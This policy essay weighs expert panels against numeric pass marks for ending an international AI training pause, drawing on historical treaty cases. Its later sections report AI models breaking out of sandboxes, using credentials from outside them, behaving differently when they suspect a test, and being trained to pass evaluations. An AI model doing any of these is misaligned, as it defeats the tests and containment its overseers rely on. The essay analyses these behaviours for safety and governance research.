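In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, a body of governments, voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised a scientific assessment "by 1990 at the latest", after which it would "consider" other limits. Several governments described the halt as temporary. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) quotes Britain's delegation as saying in 1981 that it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". Joji Morishita, a Japanese official who later chaired the Commission, wrote in defense of whaling, but the wording of the decision supports his claim that the halt was meant to be temporary.

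The decision did not require anyone to lift the ban, even if the assessment went well. Raising a catch limit above zero takes three-quarters of the votes. If all 89 current members voted, 23 could keep the ban in place.

The Commission's scientists spent about eight years on a formula called the Revised Management Procedure. It calculates a yearly catch limit from past catches and estimates of whale numbers, allowing for the error in those estimates. According to The Independent's 1993 report *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, it would forbid hunting any population below 54 percent of its natural size and let populations recover to more than 70 percent. The scientists tested it in simulations that included environmental disasters and badly misreported catches. One of them, Doug Butterworth, said almost every fishery in the world would have to close if the same rule applied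 to fish.

The scientists unanimously recommended the formula, but in 1993 the Commission declined to adopt it. Philip Hammond, the British chairman of its Scientific Committee, resigned in protest. He told The Independent that the reasons "were nothing to do with science, they were political". He pointed out that adopting the formula would not have ended the moratorium, because governments still had to agree on observers and humane killing.

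A year later the Commission accepted the formula but barred its use until governments had agreed on an inspection scheme, among other things. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) notes that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including those of blue, humpback and right whales, which was a good reason to want inspectors. But at the same annual meeting the Commission also banned commercial whaling in the Southern Ocean "irrespective of the conservation status" of the whales there, so no count of whales, however high or reliable, could make hunting there legal. This suggests that many of the governments demanding inspectors would have opposed whaling anyway.

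Negotiators met more than 40 times about inspection before the talks collapsed in the mid-2000s. Opponents of whaling said the whaling countries had resisted international observers and refused to pay for enforcement. Morishita says whenever those countries accepted a condition, their opponents thought of another.

The formula also required a political choice. Its users must set a tuning level, the share of the original population that should remain after 100 years. Øien, Biuw and colleagues (2024), in *Previous, current and future monitoring and management of common minke whales*, report that the scientists tested levels of 0.60, 0.66 and 0.72 and found all three acceptable. The Commission chose 0.72. Norway, which objected to the moratorium and so is not bound by it, uses 0.60. For Icelandic coastal waters in 2026, the formula allows a catch of 134 minke whales at 0.60, 56 percent more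 than the 86 allowed at 0.72, according to the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Minke whale Balaenoptera acutorostrata* (2026).

Outsiders also had trouble checking the mathematics. *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a letter in The Independent answering Hammond, objected that nobody outside the committee had confirmed its simulation results. Three decades later, Øien and colleagues admit that few experts know enough to run the simulations that accompany each review of the formula. A numeric test can therefore leave governments as dependent on specialists as a panel would, unless the calculation is simple enough for each side to repeat.

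Some opponents accused the scientists of bias. The American animal-protection newspaper Animal People, in *Save the whales! DID CLINTON SELL OUT WHALES TO SELL MISSILES?*, called their committee "Japanese-and-Norwegian-dominated". That is hard to reconcile with a unanimous recommendation from a committee under a British chairman, and the Commission eventually accepted the formula. Governments mainly disagreed about whether to allow commercial whaling at all. Britain, Australia and others opposed it, whereas the formula only calculated how many whales people could kill without depleting them. These governments were entitled to their view, and to ask, as in the letter to the newspaper, why a minority intent on whaling should prevail. But a whaling country that had accepted the halt in return for a scientific review had reason to feel cheated.

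In 2018 the Commission rejected a Japanese plan to allow whaling from healthy populations. It also voted 40 to 27 for a declaration reaffirming the moratorium, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018). Japan left the following year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, Digital Journal reported. The most recent proposal to reopen the question, from Antigua and Barbuda, was withdrawn on the last day of a meeting in Hobart in October 2026 (*International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). The limit is still zero, 36 years after the deadline for the review. Only countries that the moratorium does not bind use the scientists' formula to set quotas.

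This is evidence against relying on expert panels, since governments ignored unanimous experts, but it is equally strong evidence against relying on a number alone. The whaling countries had a published formula that gave a definite catch limit for any population with adequate data, but they had not promised to apply the limit it produced. An AI treaty might let training restart once inspectors find 99 of every 100 planted faults. It would have the same gap if it only required the two governments to "consider" the inspection result.

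### Waste on the seabed

Under the London Convention of 1972, countries could dump low-level radioactive waste, such as contaminated clothing and equipment, in the deep ocean if they issued a permit. Britain dumped the most in the Atlantic, and Japan planned to start in the Pacific. In February 1983 the Pacific island states of Kiribati and Nauru proposed a total ban. The parties instead voted 19 to 6 for a Spanish resolution to halt dumping while scientists reviewed the risks. The resolution was not binding, and Britain planned to continue dumping, but the British seamen's union refused to crew the ship that would carry the waste.

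The experts reported in 1985 that they had found no scientific or technical grounds for treating sea dumping differently from other ways of disposing of the waste. The halt would probably have ended if it had depended on that question alone. Instead, the parties extended it indefinitely and asked for further studies, including one on whether anyone could prove that dumping would not harm human life or seriously damage the sea. They also asked about the political, legal, economic and social aspects of dumping.

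Scientists can show that a risk is small, but they can't prove that something will never do harm. The new standard was therefore almost impossible to meet, and the dumping countries faced it after they had already met the old one. A second panel, which included government experts, worked until 1993. That October the Russian navy dumped liquid nuclear waste in the Sea of Japan, which outraged the Japanese government and helped turn it against dumping. In November the parties voted 37 to 0 for a binding ban, with Britain, France, Belgium, China and Russia abstaining. The ban provides for a new scientific study every 25 years, but no finding ends it automatically.

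Suspected bias played some part, as critics distrusted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advised on safe levels, because its tasks include promoting nuclear energy. Yet a panel with no ties to the industry would hardly have satisfied Kiribati. Its people gained nothing from Japanese or British reactors, so they had no reason to accept even a tiny risk from the waste. Radiologists could not settle who ought to bear that risk by estimating its size.

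The suspension would also stay in place until a majority voted to end it, so opponents of dumping did not have to refute the experts of 1985.

### Disarming Iraq

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with it. Under Resolution 687, passed in April 1991 after Iraq's defeat, the ban on Iraqi exports would end when the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its ballistic missiles with ranges above 150 kilometers. The IAEA would judge the nuclear part, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would judge the rest.

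The inspectors could only report to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members had a veto. A veto usually stops the Council from imposing sanctions, but these sanctions had no end date, so a single veto could keep them in force indefinitely.

Iraq made the inspectors' task very hard. Until 1995, it denied having had an offensive biological weapons program. It had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and kept too few records to prove it. UNSCOM had good reason to doubt each new declaration, and Iraq found that even true statements did not bring the sanctions closer to an end. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led search team concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

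UNSCOM borrowed much of its staff from governments and relied heavily on American intelligence and equipment. Iraq accused it of spying for the United States. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications, partly for its own purposes. Richard Butler, the Australian who led UNSCOM, denied having worked for Washington. His inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, hours before the United States and Britain began bombing the country. The Council replaced UNSCOM a year later with a body whose staff were UN employees, but Iraq kept them out until November 2002.

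So the accusation of bias had some basis, and it helped destroy the inspecting body. But the sanctions might have continued even with neutral inspectors. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift them while Saddam Hussein was in power. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that they should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. The Council had written a test for disarmament, but the United States, which could veto lifting the sanctions, wanted a different government in Baghdad. The Council lifted most of the sanctions in May 2003, after American troops had removed Saddam.

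The two problems made each other worse. A government that wants to overthrow a regime has an obvious use for inspectors who can enter that regime's military sites, so the American goal made Iraq's suspicions more plausible. It also left Iraq with less to gain from cooperating. Chinese or American officials would have similar worries about foreign inspectors in their data centers, particularly if the other side had said publicly that it meant to stay ahead.

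### A date or a finding

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to avoid an open-ended test. Some restrictions would end on a fixed date, or earlier if the IAEA reached its "broader conclusion", a finding that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency must be satisfied that nothing is hidden, which usually takes inspectors several years of wide access.

| Restriction | Latest end date | Could an IAEA finding end it sooner? |
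|---|---|---|
| UN limits on trade in conventional arms | October 18, 2020 | Yes |
| UN limits on missile activity and technology | October 18, 2023 | Yes |
| UN Security Council's remaining role under the deal | October 18, 2025 | No |

The experts' finding could end a restriction early but not extend it. If the agency was biased against Iran or slow, the restriction would still end on the set date. Iran could therefore accept a foreign body as judge without giving it the power to make a restriction permanent.

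The IAEA never reached the broader conclusion, so the restrictions expired on their scheduled dates. In August 2020 the United States, which had left the deal, asked the Security Council to extend the arms restrictions. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it, and the restrictions expired that October, when Iran's stock of enriched uranium was roughly ten times the deal's limit. The main weakness of a fixed date is that it lifts restrictions whether or not the danger has passed. The missile restrictions expired in October 2023, though Britain, France and Germany kept their own sanctions because of Iran's breaches.

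The deal also included a safeguard, known as snapback, for restoring sanctions. If a participant complained of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one government could bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, less than two months before it would have expired. They say the sanctions returned in September, but Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid.

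Iran's accusations against the IAEA escalated that same summer. On June 12 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iranian officials said the agency had helped justify the attack, and Iran suspended cooperation with it. The dispute badly harmed inspection but did not affect the restrictions that had already expired on set dates.

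### Whether to give a technical body the verdict

Governments can also protect experts by not asking them to judge. The organization that monitors the nuclear test ban runs more than 300 stations worldwide, which record seismic waves, sounds and radioactive particles, and sends the data to every member state. The treaty leaves the final judgment on whether an event was a nuclear explosion to the states. They would also vote on inspections if the treaty came into force, and each inspection would need the approval of 30 of the 51 council members.

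When North Korea tested a bomb in September 2017, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization reported the time, the place and a magnitude of about 6. Governments then announced that it was a nuclear test. They did not have to trust an official in Vienna to decide that, because their own scientists could examine the same recordings and compare them with those from other stations.

A dispute between the United States and China has since tested this arrangement. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American arms control official, accused China of secretly setting off a nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organization, replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. He added that the network is meant to detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, so it could have missed a smaller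 one. China denied the charge. The data did not settle the matter, but the organization had issued no verdict for either country to reject, and both could go on using the network.

A monitoring body that avoids making judgments can still lose its data. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian monitoring stations stopped transmitting. The Russian government said sending the data was voluntary. A body that relies on instruments in AI data centers would be equally helpless if a government disconnected them, unless the treaty treated an interruption as a breach.

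Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in Syria were originally allowed to say whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint investigation with the UN to name those responsible. The investigators blamed the Islamic State for some attacks and the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for others, including a 2017 sarin attack that killed dozens of people. Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate later that year.

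In June 2018 the organization's member states voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify who was responsible for attacks. Russia called the decision illegal, arguing that only the Security Council could assign that task. The team set up to do this issued its first report in April 2020, which blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. Russia rejected the report as biased. Russian diplomats also emphasized leaked documents in which a few of the organization's inspectors disputed an earlier finding about an attack in Douma. If a panel on AI were split, a government could use the dissent in the same way to discredit the panel's findings.

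The power to name culprits still led the member states to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time they had done this to any member. But the verdicts persuaded neither Syria nor Russia, and Syria opened up to inspectors only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Members can act on a verdict that the culprit rejects if most of them can punish it without its consent. But a treaty between two powers would need the accused's consent to continue.

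### Suspected bias and different goals

If a government that refused a finding would have accepted the same one from experts it fully trusted, the problem was suspected bias, and a better panel or a measurement that both sides can repeat might solve it. If it would still have refused, the parties wanted different things, and no choice of experts would have helped.

| Case | Who could keep the restriction in place? | Suspected bias | Disagreement over the goal |
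|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling | Just over a quarter of the votes | Minor | Decisive |
| Radioactive waste | A majority of the parties | Some | Decisive |
| Iraq | Any permanent member of the Security Council | Serious, with good grounds | Decisive for the United States |
| Iran's arms and missiles | Nobody after the date, short of snapback | Serious by 2025 | Serious, but the date settled it |

Judging whether any evidence would have satisfied a government is partly guesswork, because governments rarely admit that none would. They find it easier to call an inspector biased or ask for another study than to say that a promised review was never going to matter. Russia supported the joint investigation in Syria until investigators blamed a Russian ally, which suggests that its later complaints about method were not its main reason for opposing it. By contrast, any government in Iraq's place would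 have had reason to object to UNSCOM after the reports of eavesdropping.

These cases only partly support Porter's thesis. Distrust pushes governments toward explicit rules, as it did when the Whaling Commission asked for a formula that could cope with false catch reports. But a formula can remove only doubts about the people making the judgment. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels had more influence than the whaling scientists, probably in part because the governments they advised already agreed that they wanted to save the ozone layer.

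Washington and Beijing might agree on the goal when they sign a pause and disagree a few years later. Suppose both sign because they fear losing control of AI, and the pause happens to preserve an American lead. American officials could then come to value the pause for that lead, much as some governments came to value the whaling moratorium for reasons that had little to do with whale numbers. If ending the pause required a new decision by both governments, American officials could block it by withholding consent, without having to attack the experts or the formula. Chinese negotiators would have to anticipate this before signing.

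## Writing the test for resuming AI training

A limit on training is comparatively easy to put into numbers because it applies to what goes into a model. An engineer can multiply chips by hours to check whether a run stays under 10^24 FLOP without knowing anything about the resulting model. A test for resuming training is harder to put into numbers because it has to establish whether a larger model that nobody has trained yet would be safe, and there is no agreed unit for measuring that.

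Some other dangerous industries have numerical safety goals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a reactor's core should suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites as an example of a quantified risk level. Engineers estimate such risks by multiplying failure rates. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and each of two backup pumps fails one time in 100, all three fail together about once in 10 million years. The method works because engineers have long records of how pumps behave and pumps mostly fail independently. AI developers have no comparable records, and a model working against its safeguards could defeat several at once.

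Developers rely instead on evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. Scholefield and colleagues point out that slightly rewording a question can greatly change the result, and that nobody can list in advance all the ways a model could cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe.

Evaluations give the clearest evidence of safety when a model is too weak to do damage. According to the researcher Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that passes may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Showing that a model is weak is little use for ending a pause, though, because governments would restart training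 to get stronger models.

The pause also makes the test harder to write, because while it lasts inspectors can test only old models and small new ones. Scher and colleagues argue that once AI systems are able to take over, people could not recover from a mistake, so researchers would have only one chance to find out whether their safety methods still work. Any resumption test therefore involves predicting how strong models will behave from the behavior of weaker ones.

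### Who would judge

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, according to Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The statement does not specify who would decide whether these conditions are met. If 70 percent of AI researchers thought that training could safely resume, one government could call that a broad consensus and another could disagree, citing the remaining 30 percent.

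Public support is easier to measure. The organizers' polling found that 64 percent of people agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo, according to the blogger thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. But American officials would doubt a poll from a country whose government controls the news media, and Chinese officials might suspect American companies of buying a favorable result with advertising. The two conditions are also only a minimum, so meeting them would not oblige anyone to lift the ban.

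MIRI's list of conditions is longer, and none of them includes a numerical threshold. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have a record of solving problems over several years and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build a superintelligence. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

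The US and Chinese governments would decide whether the test had been met. The agreement would have no end date, and its restrictions would stay in place until both governments agreed to lift them. A government could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, so it could not quickly return to training.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have given the decision to a council of fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority could have changed the FLOP thresholds even if both the United States and China objected. For medium-sized runs, a developer could have gone ahead if the agency neither responded to its request within 30 days nor asked for more time.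 Under the newer draft, the developer has to wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty in which a network of government AI safety institutes would audit every model above a compute threshold. The institutes would have to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, and governments would have to pause its development if the institutes found such a risk. This wording leaves a gap for cases where the institutes are not convinced that a model is safe but have not found it dangerous either.

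The proposal also has no voting rule for institutes that disagree. Because examining a model's inner workings requires security clearance, an institute may be able to do it only for models from its own country. American officials, for example, would then have to accept Chinese findings about Chinese models. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though five Chinese organizations together did similar work.

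PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants an international agency to approve large training runs only if their safety "can be guaranteed". No engineer can guarantee that a complex machine will never fail. PauseAI accepts that, under this standard, powerful models should never be trained if the alignment problem turns out to be unsolvable.

OpenAI has already had to decide when to restart training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described a two-week pause in part of the company's training, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and signs that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Staff checked suspended work item by item and let some of it resume under tighter security. The largest planned run stayed on hold until OpenAI had "more evidence of alignment", but the company did not say how much evidence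 would be enough.

OpenAI has since moved toward formal rules, but without a pass mark. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documents before any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. In a later proposal for rules that all laboratories would share, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help judge when a model reaches a limit. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company left open what developers must show to go past that limit. So OpenAI, which has full access to its own models, has not suggested a unit for deciding when training can continue.

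### Whether MIRI's draft has an exit plan

Some AI safety researchers who share MIRI's fears object that its draft has no exit plan. Scher and colleagues do say that after the treaty takes effect, the world should work on alignment, misuse, social upheaval and concentrated power, and then put the solutions into practice, but they describe that last stage in one sentence.

The critics prefer a "controlled takeoff," in which governments would bring AI development under joint control, let developers build the most powerful models that people can still reliably contain, and use those models for safety research. They think a halt lasting decades would probably collapse before anyone had solved the problem, as similar agreements often did in their war games. They also worry that MIRI's restrictions on research would slow safety work.

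Defenders of the draft reply that it creates a body that could change the rules and approve larger training runs once developers had convincing safety cases. They think that anyone who specified the evidence today would be guessing, and that better-informed people should decide later. The critics answer that a body that approved ever larger runs would be overseeing a controlled takeoff. If so, the two camps disagree less about where AI development should end up than about what evidence should count.

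The critics would accept evidence of control, which means that people can contain a model even if it tries to escape. Inspectors can measure this fairly directly by having skilled attackers try to break out and counting how often they succeed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's strongest models, used as attackers, found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. MIRI wants evidence of alignment, meaning confidence that the model would not try to escape, and nobody knows how to quantify that.

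MIRI has a good reason not to settle for control, because a count of failed escapes goes out of date when a more capable model arrives. Scher and colleagues accept in the 2026 version of their paper that automating alignment research with AI might work for developers much more cautious than today's, but they call it an irresponsible gamble.

The critics are right that the draft settles who can end the pause but not what evidence should persuade them. Two friendly governments might manage with that, but either of two rivals could reject any evidence, much as opponents of whaling could after the scientists had finished their formula. Scher and colleagues foresee a less orderly ending, in which leaders weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of dropping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government in that position would be more likely to stay in the agreement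 if it knew what evidence would end the pause.

### Trying out a pass mark

Anthropic's 2026 safety results show what a numeric test might involve. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program from other systems, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent, compared with 39 percent for the older Mythos 5.

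If a treaty allowed training to restart once the best existing models scored below 5 percent, Mythos 5 would fail and the two newer models would pass. With a threshold of 1 percent, all three would fail. Neither threshold follows from the danger itself, and negotiators who had seen the scores would know which one suited their own companies.

Zero violations is the most obvious pass mark, but no finite test can prove that a model never misbehaves. If a model completes *k* independent scenarios without a violation, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that its true violation rate is below about 3/*k*. They would need about 30,000 scenarios in a row without a violation to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. A model that handled a million similar tasks a day at that rate would still commit about 100 violations daily.

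Another reason for a rival to doubt a good score is that models often suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 said so more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic said that this makes the model's behavior in the real world harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

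In the worst case, a model would follow the rules whenever it suspected a test and break them whenever it did not. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of scenarios, it would score 4 percent and pass. Mythos 5.2 may not be like this, since a model can suspect a test without changing its behavior, and the 96 percent figure comes from a different set of tests. But a Chinese official who had only the 3.1 percent figure could not rule out the worst case.

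Developers can also train for the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that training older Claude models on cases similar to a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, reducing its own misbehavior on one test to about zero. A company under a treaty would have a strong incentive to use the quick method of training on similar cases, because it would need only the score. The governments could each write half of the scenarios and keep them secret until the day of the test.

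Someone also has to decide which tests count. OpenAI has described an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways the company's existing evaluations had not caught. Staff noticed because they were monitoring a small trial. They paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what they had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored access. This was sensible for a company, but the same procedure would be a problem in a treaty. If either government could add a test after the model had passed the old ones, it could prolong the pause forever, but if neither could, inspectors might have to approve a model with a known fault. One compromise would be to let each side add a fixed number of tests, up to a deadline before the trial.

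Repeating the measurement would help with some of these doubts, but MIRI's draft makes that difficult because governments might receive only a summary of the technical body's results. A government that cannot repeat the measurement has to trust whoever made it, so a number would lose much of its advantage over a panel.

The planted-fault test described at the beginning avoids the problem of suspicious models, because it measures the inspectors' tools. To pass, inspectors have to find at least 99 of 100 faults in each of two separate trials. A tool that finds 95 percent of faults on average would pass both trials only about once in 700 attempts. But a tool that averages 99 percent would pass both only 54 percent of the time, because it would often miss two or more faults in a trial by bad luck. The parties could use more faults, or set the pass mark a little below the quality they want.

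### When a number beats a panel

A numeric test may be worse than good scientists at judging safety and still be the better choice for a government that does not trust the scientists. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a numeric test gives the wrong answer 30 percent of the time and an honest panel 10 percent of the time. A panel that the rival has captured, through pressure, bribery or the choice of members, is always wrong. If *c* is the chance of capture, the panel's overall chance of error is

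0.1 × (1 − *c*) + *c* = 0.1 + 0.9*c*

This is above 30 percent when *c* is above 0.2/0.9, or about 22 percent. A government that thinks capture is likelier than that should prefer the number. More generally, if the numeric test errs with probability *n* and an honest panel with probability *h*, the break-even chance of capture is

*c* = (*n* − *h*) / (1 − *h*)

The table shows how it changes with the assumptions.

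| Numeric test errs | Honest panel errs | Prefer the number if capture is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 10% | 44% |
| 30% | 5% | 26% |
| 30% | 20% | 13% |

The assumption that a captured panel is always wrong is harsh, because the panel would give the answer the rival wants, which will sometimes be correct. If it is correct half the time, the break-even chance in the first row rises from 22 to 50 percent. A rival might also rig the numeric test, for example by training models on leaked scenarios. If the chance of this is 20 percent, and a rigged test is always wrong, the break-even chance rises from 22 to 38 percent. The case for a number is therefore stronger when the test is better and harder to rig.

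Both governments have to sign, so the panel must be acceptable to the more suspicious one. If Washington puts the chance of capture at 10 percent and Beijing puts it at 40 percent, then under the figures in the first row, Beijing would refuse a panel that Washington liked.

It also matters which side captures the panel. Suppose a government considers restarting too early ten times as bad as waiting too long, and thinks a restart is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. By its reckoning, a panel that always voted to continue the pause would do slightly less harm on average than an honest panel that errs 10 percent of the time in each direction. A panel that always voted to restart would do about nine times as much harm as the honest one. This government therefore has little to fear from capture by supporters of the pause. A government that mainly fears falling behind would worry more about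 capture by supporters of the pause than by supporters of a restart.

The voting rule affects how easily a government can capture the panel. Suppose the panel described earlier has fifteen scientists, five from each country and five outsiders, and training restarts if ten vote for it. Assume that each government can tell its own five how to vote and has an independent 10 percent chance of winning over each outsider. A government that wants to block a restart needs only one outsider, and it has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one. A government that wants to force a restart on its rival needs all five, and its chance of getting them is 1 in 100,000. Requiring ten votes therefore protects against a rushed restart but makes it easy for a government to prolong the pause.

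If eight votes were enough, either government would need three of the five outsiders, and its chance of getting them would be less than 1 percent, so both sides would be much better protected against capture. But three honest outsiders could side with one country's scientists and restart training over the other country's objections, and a great power might find that harder to accept than a slow panel.

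### Whom a veto helps

The governments could let a panel make a binding decision, have it advise them before they vote, use a numeric test, or set a date. The default rule, which determines what happens if no decision is made, affects all of these designs because a government that dislikes the likely result can try to prevent a decision.

| Design | If the pause continues by default | If the pause lapses by default |
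|---|---|---|
| Binding panel | A government can prolong the pause by keeping the panel from meeting | A government can end the pause by keeping the panel from meeting |
| Advisory panel, then a vote in which both governments must agree | Either government can prolong the pause | Either government can end the pause |
| Numeric test | A government can prolong the pause by obstructing the measurement | A government can end the pause by obstructing the measurement |
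| Fixed date | Does not apply | Either government can end the pause by refusing to extend it |

Obstruction of this kind has disabled a binding panel before. The World Trade Organization's member states appointed the seven judges of its appeals court by consensus. The United States objected to some of the court's rulings. Without having to persuade anyone that the rulings were wrong, it blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges were left to hear a case.

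Under MIRI's draft, the pause continues by default, so a veto over resuming training helps whichever government favors the pause more. With a cap far below the best existing models, that could well be the United States, because its companies would keep their lead. If the pause lapsed by default, a veto over extending it would help the government better prepared to race, which could also be the United States, since its companies own far more chips.

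China therefore has less to gain from a veto than it may seem. It might do better with a rule that neither side can block, such as a numeric test with an automatic result. This would change if China expected to overtake the United States in chips, or if it feared a dangerous restart more than staying behind.

A fixed date gives the follower the most certainty, but the restrictions would end whether or not the danger had passed, as in the Iran deal. Both countries would also spend the last year of the pause collecting chips and preparing the largest training runs they could. MIRI thinks the halt may need to last for decades, and no government can know today which year would be late enough.

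The WTO also removes the veto by adopting a trade panel's report unless all members, including the country that won, agree to reject it. An AI treaty could do the same with a numeric test. Training would restart if models passed and stay paused if they failed, unless both governments voted otherwise. The treaty could also provide that if one government fails to send technicians, the other's count stands, so that neither gains by staying away.

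### The case for a panel and the case against

The United States and China have already accepted panels in trade disputes, which is the best reason to think that rivals could accept one here. In 2014, WTO panels and the WTO's appeals court ruled against China's limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics, in a case brought by the United States, the European Union and Japan. China removed its export quotas the next year. It had joined the WTO knowing that foreign experts might rule against it, because membership was worth more to it than the cases it would lose.

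Supporters of a panel can also point out that an AI agreement would require greater sacrifices elsewhere. Under MIRI's draft, a Chinese inspector in an American data center could refuse permission for a medium-sized training run, and an American inspector could do the same in China. A government that accepted this might also accept a panel of five neutral scientists. A panel could also notice that a model had recognized that it was being tested, while a formula would let the model pass.

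A panel would also be easier to accept if each decision mattered less. The two governments could let it raise the limit only tenfold at a time, such as from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, with a year of testing between increases. A government that lost one vote would face a modest setback, and there would be another vote a year later. Both governments would also want the most accurate judge available if they came to fear losing control of AI more than they feared each other.

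However, the United States disabled the WTO's appeals court over much smaller stakes than a ruling on AI would involve. A bad trade ruling costs money, and the loser can ignore it and accept higher tariffs in return. A country might lose its military position because of a bad ruling on AI, or the ruling might help produce a system that nobody can control.

The changes in MIRI's drafts support the skeptics. MIRI wants an agreement more than almost anyone, and it first proposed a council of fifteen that decided by majority. It then replaced this with a council in which the United States and China must agree, explaining that decision-making power should reflect geopolitical realities. MIRI now writes that these two may remain the only members. It apparently concluded that neither country would let others outvote it.

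Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, goes further in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He doubts that Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead, or that Washington would accept a freeze it could not check. He prefers restraints that benefit each country whatever its rival does, such as keeping humans in charge of lethal weapons. He also argues that nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor, so his objection applies to numeric tests as well as panels. If he is right about inspection, the governments will not sign a pause and will not need to choose a test for ending one.

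The case against a panel looks stronger for a single binding decision on a full restart, because it rests on how both governments have behaved when a ruling threatened something they cared about. The case for a panel is better when the decisions are small and frequent. The two governments could start by having a joint panel review medium-sized training runs, with each government free to overrule it. After a few years, they could count how often the American and Chinese scientists had voted against their own governments' wishes. If the scientists had never done so, both governments would know to put the chance of capture high, while frequent dissent would give them some evidence for a lower estimate, which until then would be a guess.
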